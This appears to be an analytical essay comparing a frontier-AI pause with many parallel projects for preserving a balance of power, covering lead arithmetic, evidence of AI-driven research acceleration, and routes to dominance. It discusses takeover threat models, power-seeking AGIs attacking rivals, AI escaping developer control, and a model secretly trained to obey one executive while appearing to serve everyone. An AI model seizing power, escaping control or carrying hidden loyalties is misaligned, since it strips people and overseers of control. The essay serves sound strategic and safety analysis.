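# Pausing frontier AI or keeping many parallel projects: which better preserves a balance of power?

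## What are the two proposals, and what balance are they meant to protect?

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. Some of the companies building it hope to reach superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever first controlled such a system might be able to overpower everyone else, and a system that nobody could control might end up in charge itself. Two proposals aim to prevent either outcome. Under a pause, developers either stop raising the capability of their systems (a halt) or accept a limit on how fast they raise it (a slowdown). Under the alternative, many parallel projects, each a company or state programme under separate control, keep developing AI, with none far ahead of the rest. Supporters of both proposals want to preserve a balance of power, in which no single actor can impose its will on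 all the others because the rest can resist it, alone or together.

### Buterin's choice

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay that described both proposals as alternatives to a third plan, in which one body builds the most advanced AI and everyone else concentrates on governing that body well. Buterin thought many people who worry about AI were heading toward this plan by default. One scheme at the time was for a multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI, and he expected that such a consortium, if it succeeded, would in effect become a minimal world government. People who disliked that prospect could either try to delay advanced AI for everyone or aim for "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none grows far more powerful than the rest.

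Buterin had also run nine polls asking whether people would rather see a single entity monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. On each of three online platforms, he ran one poll with a corporation as the monopolist, one with a government and one with a multinational body. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

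Clark, in his AI newsletter *Import AI 351*, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". They were certainly unscientific. The samples were small, respondents chose whether to answer, and most of them presumably followed Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder whose audience tends to distrust central authority. The nine polls were also not independent of each other. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from one odd platform, or from dislike of governments in particular, but a bias shared by Buterin's whole audience would affect all nine.

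The wording of the polls limits what can be learned from them more than the sampling does. Respondents chose between a monopoly and a delay, with no option for many parallel projects, so the results cannot settle which of the two proposals people prefer. The delay on offer would also apply to everyone, with no inspectors and no cheating. The results do hint that people in this audience distrusted every candidate for sole builder of advanced AI. Buterin read them in much the same way. He wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, with compulsory open source for whatever stayed legal, might prove more popular than licensing schemes that confine development to a few firms. His own hopes, however, lay in defensive technology and closer ties between human minds and machines, and he doubted that many parallel AIs would stay in balance.

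Both proposals have since become more specific. Advocates of restraint now often speak of "pacing", a slowdown that gives researchers more time for safety and security work. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that American companies should pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible, whereas Buterin proposed a delay for everyone. A slowdown that binds only the leaders changes the distance between them and their followers, so tilmanr and Schaeffer treat the size of the gap under a slowdown as the quantity to estimate.

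On the other side, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes two kinds of "polytheistic" future, in which there are many AIs rather than one. In an "AI-oligopoly", a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable equilibrium, which analysts can study with game theory, as they would a few rival firms. In a "fully diluted" world, there are almost infinitely many AIs, and economics and evolutionary biology are better tools. Millidge sees advantages in a world of many AIs: a developer that comes second loses little more than some market share, and people can learn from a flawed early system before building the next. He also recognises the usual objection that competition may favour the AIs that care least about people. Keeping a dozen or so frontier projects alive would produce an oligopoly at most, so arguments about vast populations of AIs apply only partly to that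 proposal.

### One agency at the top

Both camps want to avoid a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom himself was fairly friendly to the idea. Such an agency would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, because the colonies could defy it.

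A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions and otherwise intervened so little that people would hardly notice it. Bostrom allowed that a moral code alone could be a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may come to govern the whole world. A singleton could also include many different people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

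In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties that each act sensibly on their own produce a result they would all rather avoid. His first example is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He also worried about a scramble for space that uses up the resources everyone is after, and about evolutionary pressures that nobody chose and that lead to a terrible outcome. He included the danger that the two proposals address, that one state or elite group obtains superintelligence first and uses it against the rest. He thought a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by the winner of a race. The race to build AI is also a coordination problem of this type, because a developer that would stop if all the others did may carry on if it expects them to continue. A pause requires independent powers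 to agree to end the race, whereas a singleton could order it to end.

Bostrom gave the case against a singleton in the same paper. If a singleton goes bad, "all the eggs are in one basket". A country that ruins its own economy today falls behind its competitors. Its neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and better-run societies nearby give reformers an example to cite. A bad singleton would face no such outside correction. He thought it might also be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers before they emerged.

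Buterin explained more concretely how a regime could become permanent. Even despotic empires used to leave pockets of freedom, because rulers could not watch everyone and had to delegate to local agents who diluted their orders. AI can do that watching, and machines can replace the soldiers and officials who have at times refused orders. With both in place, he feared, a totalitarian regime could stay in power forever. No regime has tested this, and "forever" is a strong claim to make about technologies that do not yet exist. But even an uncertain risk matters, because an error that nobody can reverse does far more harm than one that later generations can fix.

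Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form some sort of singleton. He pointed to the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This extrapolation is loose, since empires also fall apart, and he called the question open. If he is right, any balance of power is temporary, and the important question is how the world moves out of it.

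### When a lead is decisive

A singleton could form by consent, but the worry about AI is mostly that one could form through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or resources large enough to take and keep control of the world. Bostrom coined the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of advantage that makes complete world domination possible. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defined it more strictly, requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Under this definition, a balance of power has a definite condition, which is that some rival or coalition of rivals still has at least one move that works. A project can therefore be ahead of each competitor individually without holding a decisive advantage, as long as the others could stop it by acting together.

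A lead in the ordinary sense is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current level, but the number of months alone does not show whether the lead is decisive. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, argues that this depends on circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that could wreck civilisation and itself in one attack would be a very good reason to worry, even though it would have no decisive strategic advantage.

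An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates, and multipolar if there are several actors, none of which can override the others. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes the multipolar case as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Takahashi's version of this scenario is closer to a pause than to the open race among many developers that people often mean by "multipolar". In it, outside factors stop AI systems from improving before any of them gains a decisive advantage. One such factor is international treaties, which states sign because they see the danger. He adds that a singleton may still arise later if relations among the developers or among the machines change. So either proposal could lead to a multipolar world, but reaching it would not make it permanent.

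### Balance between whom?

The phrase "no single actor" doesn't specify which actors count. Power can be balanced between AI systems, between the companies that build them, or between states. It can also be balanced between a government and its citizens, who can vote, strike, desert or quietly fail to cooperate, and between people and machines as a whole. Buterin's essay illustrates how the relation between rulers and ruled might shift. He wrote that the same managerial technology that allowed OpenAI to serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees would also let a political elite of 500 keep an iron grip on a country.

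Balance at one level can coexist with domination at another. Suppose two great powers each have an army and a police force made up of obedient machines. Neither can conquer the other, and the stand-off may be even firmer than it would be with human troops. Inside each country, however, the ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and citizens have no effective way to resist or escape. This world is multipolar if we count only states, even though its people live under two dictatorships.

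The two proposals protect different balances of power. Parallel projects most directly protect the balance between companies and between the AI systems they run. They do little by themselves for citizens whose government has taken over the local projects. A pause mainly protects the balance between people and machines, by keeping AI below the level at which human cooperation stops mattering. It leaves existing inequalities between states or companies roughly unchanged, at least if everyone stops together.

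### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

A few American companies lead frontier AI, with many other developers close behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. In June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released a model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says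 the gap may be up to nine months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. There are dozens of independent projects if we count companies, but mostly just two if we count the governments that could commandeer them.

### Four tests

The first question about either proposal is whether it prevents dominance, meaning whether it keeps every company, state and machine, including whoever enforces the rules, from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An arrangement that stops one company from overtaking another may still do nothing about a government that controls both.

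Risk of catastrophe needs a separate test, because a catastrophe can happen even if no one dominates the world. Evenly matched powers could go to war, or an AI could escape its developers' control and do enormous damage without taking power. A proposal might reduce the risk of domination but raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by spreading dangerous systems among many actors.

Another consideration is feasibility of agreement, meaning whether rivals, above all the United States and China, could accept the arrangement and check that the others keep to it (verification). A pause depends on verification. Parallel projects look easier because developers are already competing and need no treaty to continue. But nothing obliges a leader to wait for the rest, and rules to keep the projects evenly matched would also need agreement and verification.

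Finally, durability is how long the arrangement would last once in place. A singleton might be permanent, whereas any balance has to be maintained year after year, and a single failure could end it. A pause that collapses after ten years still delays the race by ten years. The value of that delay depends on what people do with the time and how far apart the competitors are when the race resumes.

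## When would a lead in AI turn into permanent dominance?

Today, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has the better product for six months. That lead would matter far more if AI improved so quickly that six months separated a useful assistant from a superintelligence, and if the leader could turn the difference into power before anyone caught up. Nobody knows whether either condition will hold, but the effect of growth on a lead is easy to calculate.

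### The arithmetic of a lead

If a follower always reaches the leader's level of capability six months later, the gap between them at any moment equals the progress the leader made in the previous six months.

If capability grows exponentially and doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lead equals about 1.67 doublings, so the leader is about 3.2 times (2^1.67) as capable as the follower. That ratio stays the same over time. If capability instead rose by the same amount every month, the leader's relative advantage would shrink. Two years after starting from zero, the leader would have a third more capability than the follower (24 months of progress against 18), and after ten years about 5% more.

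Growth can also be faster than exponential. In hyperbolic growth, for example, capability at time t is C/(T−t), where T is a fixed future date and C is a constant that sets the scale. With t in months, a follower six months behind has capability C/(T−t+6), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 6/(T−t), which grows as t approaches T.

| Time left before the leader reaches T | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
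|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 3 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | about 27 |

On this curve each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, and the formula gives infinite capability at T. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth would have to leave the curve before then. The gap between leader and follower opens late. A year before T, the follower has two thirds of the leader's capability, a closer race than in the exponential example. The ratio of leader to follower passes 3.2 only in the last three months. Rivals watching each other's results could reasonably believe they were keeping up until shortly before T.

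AI capability, A, grows hyperbolically if AI's contribution to research grows in step with A. If A grows at a rate proportional to A, growth is exponential. If AI systems also do the research, so that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A, then A grows at a rate proportional to A², and the solution is C/(T−t), where C and T are constants. This is a simple model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress accelerates. It leaves out whatever might slow the process, such as ideas that get harder to find and experiments that need more chips.

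Real growth would presumably level off eventually. A follower that nobody had stopped would then reach the same plateau six months after the leader, and the ratio between them would return to 1. So fast growth alone gives the leader only a temporary advantage. To make its dominance permanent, the leader has to act while it is ahead to keep the others from ever catching up.

The lead can also lengthen in months. Suppose a leader moves at double speed for a year because its own AI does much of the research, while a follower six months behind continues at the old speed. The leader makes 24 months of old-speed progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from six months to 18 at the follower's pace. This happens only if the leader keeps its best research tools to itself, because a follower that can buy the same tools gets some of the same speed-up.

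All these figures are illustrations, because there is no unit of AI capability. The 3.6 months is the doubling time that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Task length doesn't measure power, so a system that can handle tasks three times as long might give its owner far more than three times the influence over other countries, or hardly any.

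Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show how many times better one model is than another. Benchmarks can only rank models, so even the claim that AI is improving exponentially depends on the choice of measure. For instance, Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, while time horizons rose exponentially over the same period. Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem, since it only requires ranking models and noting their dates, but it doesn't show what the leader can do in that time.

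### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

If doubling times keep shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that employs Kinniment and colleagues, put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or 21 days shorter. That looks like acceleration, but some of it may come from changes in the tests. When METR moved to its January set of tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell by 34 days, from 165 to 131.

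Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, but do worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. That limit is not very reassuring, because much of AI research is programming, though choosing what to research is a different skill.

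The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), highlights METR's further conclusions that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

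The assessment still changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the best human team in the world and no AI. They acknowledge that their forecast relies heavily on one partly secret report about one company.

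A doubling of speed is consistent with hyperbolic growth, but also with a one-time jump followed by steady exponential growth at the new pace. Only a continued rise in the pace, to four times the old rate and then eight, would distinguish the two, and nobody has seen that.

OpenAI's figures help explain what might prevent a lead in AI from turning into permanent dominance. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation. It also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range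 needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimated that by October the agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over rather than greater capability. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

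This unevenness matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects something similar, with the least automatable tasks taking up a growing share of researchers' time and compute (specialised chips and the calculation done on them) becoming a tighter limit. An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over the last fifth too, or at least to keep shrinking it.

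### How large are the leads now?

The leading American companies have tended to overtake one another rather than pull away. In Epoch AI's index, Google took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it on 16 April. That example is old, and public results are a poor guide to the current gap between these companies. They all test models internally before release, so a lead in unreleased models would be hidden. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had barely accelerated, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration plain.

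Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from almost nothing to about eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the true gap may be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. In the earlier calculation, the same effect widened the follower's lag from six months to 18.

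Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded with a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). That is very close for a model that was supposed to be half a year behind, although Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

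Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These numbers are hard to use because percentage gaps shrink automatically as models approach the top score on a test, even if the leader is months ahead on everything the test does not measure. Lewis's objection also applies to them in full. The estimates in months are better for judging dominance, and three to eight months is a reasonable reading of them. Kimi K3 is a reason to lean toward the low end for public models.

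The gap between closed and open-weight models is similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. That is a rate of 24 points a year, well above the long-run 14, which would fit a recent acceleration at the frontier, though the rate is rough because models arrive in jumps. In cyber capability, where a lead might matter sooner, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The British government's AI institute had found four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Open models limit how far behind anyone can be, so even a small country with no AI industry of its own is less than a year behind the public frontier, provided it has the chips to run them.

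Access to chips may come to matter more than a lead of some months. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers a project has depends on how many copies of its best model it can run. A project with ten times as many chips as its rival would have far more researchers, even if their models were identical. American developers have easier access to chips. ChinaTechNews describes them as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese firms make do with leaner methods. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain, and trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A Chinese project that matched the best American model could therefore still fall behind soon afterwards.

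### From capability to control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Whoever runs the project decides whose instructions the AGI follows, assuming it can be made to follow any. If an intelligence explosion then turns the AGI into a superintelligence, the project gains enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else unless they check it quickly. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building superintelligence.

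Forethought presents this as speculative. The danger is greater the faster the intelligence explosion is, the longer it lasts, and the less the project needs outside suppliers to sustain it. Forethought also acknowledges that AI progress might run into bottlenecks and that competitors might soon catch up. So even on Forethought's account, a large lead in AI has to pass through several more stages before it becomes control of anything, and rivals could interrupt it at each stage.

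Cyber operations are probably the quickest route to dominance because they need no factories. A leader could break into a rival's data centres and corrupt its training runs, which would lengthen the lead, or it could attack communications and power grids. A rival whose AI is six months behind might still defend itself, since it can find and repair many of the same weaknesses and keep its most important systems off any network. Disrupting a rival is also not the same as controlling it, because people repair power grids and a government under attack has good reason to respond with everything that still works.

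Military force takes longer to build. A superintelligence might design better drones or missile defences in an afternoon, but somebody has to mine the metal, build the factories and test the products. Robots could do that work and build more robots. The pace would then depend on how long the robot industry takes to double, which would very likely be longer than the software takes. These physical bottlenecks give followers time, and large factories are hard to hide from satellites.

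A nuclear-armed rival would be harder to overpower. To disarm it, the leader would have to disable every missile submarine and mobile launcher almost simultaneously, or build defences that stop nearly every missile, and be confident beforehand of success. An AI good enough at finding submarines could change this. Until one exists, nuclear deterrence probably protects a handful of states against outright conquest, regardless of who leads in AI. It protects them less well against slower methods, because a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a rival's economic growth.

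With fast enough growth, one country could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach 99%, it would have to produce 99 times as much as everyone else, a relative increase of about 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings. If every other economy stood still, this would take almost two centuries at 3% growth a year. It would take just over eight years if advanced AI and robots let the country's economy double every year, and about two years if it doubled every three months.

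The calculation's weak point is that it assumes the others stand still. Eight years is many times longer than any of the leads estimated above, so the leader would have to keep the new technology to itself throughout. That would be difficult because its companies would want to sell the technology and foreign engineers would copy what they could. The growing economy would also need energy and minerals, some of which other countries own. So economic growth could produce dominance in a few years only if it were extraordinarily fast or if the leader could keep followers from sharing in it, for example by withholding chips.

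Persuasion is the least predictable route. An AI far more persuasive than any diplomat or propagandist might win over foreign officials and split alliances without breaking any law. But it would need access to its audience, and governments can restrict foreign systems, as China already does with much of the internet. People also tend to become suspicious of a source once they learn whom it serves. Persuasion seems more likely to weaken resistance to a leader's other moves than to deliver control by itself.

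Theft could shrink the lead before any of these routes produced permanent dominance. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, Chinese spies could probably steal the training method and perhaps also the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A thief with the weights would immediately have an AI as good as the leader's, but could run fewer copies of it. Relying on theft to prevent dominance is awkward, though, because the same weak security would let criminals in too.

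Whether a lead becomes permanent also depends on who holds it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over. A project led by one state isn't subject to that check, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, until they got access to the model. A consortium of states might contain the whole chip supply chain and leave few strong opponents outside. Forethought still favours a consortium of democracies, on an explicitly temporary basis, if the first project is likely to end up governing the world, because having several governments in charge makes autocracy less likely, which matters more when nobody outside can resist.

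### Attack time, defence time and lag

The race between a leader's window and everyone else's response can be put into a formula. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar outcome is once a power-seeking AGI exists. Their simplest model has two such AGIs, one of which starts later. Both take equally long to reach the point where they can act. The leader then needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower the follower, and the follower needs a certain time to prepare a defence that would stop it. The leader wins if

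attack time < lag + defence time.

The leader wins if the follower's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence exceeds the time the leader needs to prepare an attack. A leader with almost no head start therefore wins if defence takes longer than attack, and a leader whose head start exceeds the attack time wins even if the follower could defend itself instantly. In one of the paper's examples, the lag averages 60 units of time (such as days), the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a unipolar outcome is practically certain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%.

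The result therefore depends almost entirely on the inputs, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use computer security research to make a provisional case for values that favour the leader. When both sides invest little, the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, and there are plenty. When both invest heavily, the defender may find nearly all the weaknesses and gain the advantage. Lag would be longer if capability advanced in unpredictable jumps, and shorter if more projects were competing.

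A leader that could win might still not attack. In a fuller version of the model, each AGI weighs the value of victory against the penalty for failure, and leaders almost always attack unless that penalty is substantial. Nuclear retaliation would be such a penalty. If failure were 20 times as bad as victory was good, attacking would be worthwhile only for a leader more than 95% sure of success. Uncertainty about who is ahead and a larger number of rivals also discourage attack.

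The model conflicts with the arithmetic of hyperbolic growth on whether the shape of the growth curve matters. Bostrom had imagined a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A front-runner with a six-month lead would become superintelligent three months before its rival reached the crossover, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the shape of the curve makes no difference, because the time both projects spend developing cancels out of the inequality.

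They get this result by treating attack and defence times as fixed, however much stronger the attacker has become. They concede that the result would not hold if the odds of success depended on relative capability, and surely the odds do depend on it. A superintelligence attacking an ordinary human-level system should need less time than one attacking its equal. Bostrom's example is more realistic on this point, and it implies that late acceleration is more dangerous than the simple model suggests.

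Other assumptions push the model too far toward unipolarity. The AGIs do not bargain, because the leader could break any deal later. A successful attack also removes the victim for good, which fits wiping a computer system better than defeating a country. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a conflict between AGIs and humanity would be more like conventional war and needs a different model. The AI systems of 2026 belong to companies inside states that have armies, so destroying China's best model would leave China with its missiles, factories and engineers.

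We can apply the inequality to a lag of seven months, about the middle of the less optimistic estimates of the American lead over China. A leader that only wanted to cripple a rival's AI project could plausibly prepare an attack in less time than that. To dominate the rival permanently, it would also have to overcome a nuclear deterrent that the rival finished building decades before the race began. The head start gives no advantage against that deterrent until AI can defeat it. If AI ever could, a lead of seven months, or even seven weeks, might be ample.

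## How would many projects keep any one from dominating?

A seven-month lead matters less if others can act against the leader within that time. Supporters of parallel projects expect other companies to restrain the leader partly by competing with it. They also expect weaker powers to form alliances, and governments to sabotage a rival's data centre if the alternative is living under that rival's rule.

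### Companies that compete

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares having several Western frontier projects with merging them into one. They think a merger would concentrate power, partly because rival projects monitor each other. Competitors employ people who can recognise misconduct in an AI project, and they gain commercially from exposing it. If there were only one project and an executive secretly trained a model to obey him while it appeared to serve everyone, few people outside the project would have the skill to notice.

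The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the public often finds faults in a released model that the developer's extensive testing missed. But outsiders can't test a model that its owner runs only in-house, and anyone planning to seize power would have good reason to keep their best model in-house. Rivals are therefore more likely to catch a hidden flaw in a released model than to discover that a secret model exists.

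Competition also spreads the technology. A company that won't sell its best model loses customers to one that will, so competing companies tend to sell better models sooner, more cheaply and to more people than a monopolist would. The buyers, who include other businesses and foreign governments, then fall less far behind the developers. This works as long as a developer gains more from selling a model than from keeping it for its own research. A model that doubles the pace of AI research might be worth more to its developer unsold, because selling it would give competitors the same speed-up. The incentive to sell could weaken just when access matters most, though a monopolist would have had little incentive to sell anyway.

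The other argument is that several companies would probably stay more independent of the government than one would. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with frontier projects however many there are, but a president has limited time to divide among them. According to a later Forethought newsletter, the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its systems would not be used for legal mass surveillance. A project inside the government could hardly have refused. But a government with several suppliers can switch to a more willing one, so a refusal protects citizens only if the other companies refuse too.

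Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but they call the question very unclear. Much of their doubt is about China. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. And politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

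They are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. They suspect that a merger would do more to stop criminals from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the resources to steal one and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

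Their conclusion depends on how they weigh the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, a lower estimate than many others in the field give. They admit that this risk, or the spread of world-ending technology, might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept all their arguments about rivals and access and still prefer the merger.

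### Alliances against the leader

Projects that can't match the leader alone may be able to match it together. Millidge draws the idea from strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a bigger empire gets more land, people and science, and so grows faster. The leading player usually keeps extending its lead until it wins against computer-controlled opponents, but human opponents see this coming and combine against the leader. He expects advanced AIs to also combine against a leader, so that one able to beat any single rival would still lose to a group of them.

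If a leader is r times as strong as each follower, and the followers' strengths simply add up, an alliance needs more than r followers to outmatch the leader. Four would be enough for the 3.2-fold gap that a six-month lead produced in the earlier example of exponential growth. On the hyperbolic curve, the alliance would need eight followers one month before the end and 28 one week before, and there may never be 28 projects only six months behind. Even these numbers may be too low, because strengths don't always add up. The strengths of armies roughly do, but 28 average codebreakers may never break a cipher that one brilliant codebreaker can.

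So the alliance has to form early, while a few members can still win. Millidge himself makes an exception for extremely fast growth, and he notes that diminishing returns to size would help the others catch up. The followers also have to know who is ahead, which is difficult if the best models are secret. Then they have to act together, even though each would prefer the others to bear the burden, and even if the leader offers one of them a share of the gains to stay out.

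Coalitions against a leader form more easily in a strategy game, where players can talk instantly and most care only about winning. Millidge concedes that past rulers communicated slowly and wanted things other than power. He thinks that fear of rival coalitions became the main limit on empires only around the 17th and 18th centuries, and that before then empires mostly failed to hold themselves together. In 2026, an alliance strong enough to stop the leading American company would probably have to include either the US government or Chinese developers. The government could take over the company instead of restraining it, and it would be very unlikely to let other American companies ally with Chinese ones.

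A successful alliance may not bring peace either. In Millidge's experience of these games, the players usually end up in two blocs of almost equal strength. That is a balance of power in the sense used here, but the blocs fight each other until the game ends.

Followers can also limit the leader without joining an alliance. A project that can't finish first still shortens the time the winner has without a rival. Millidge therefore argues that anyone who expects a singleton to be bad has reason to keep racing even after they can no longer win. This conclusion is troubling if racing makes accidents more likely.

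### Threats of sabotage

States have a more violent way to hold back a leader. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. It would expect the rival either to become dominant or to lose control of the AI, so it would threaten to wreck the project. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

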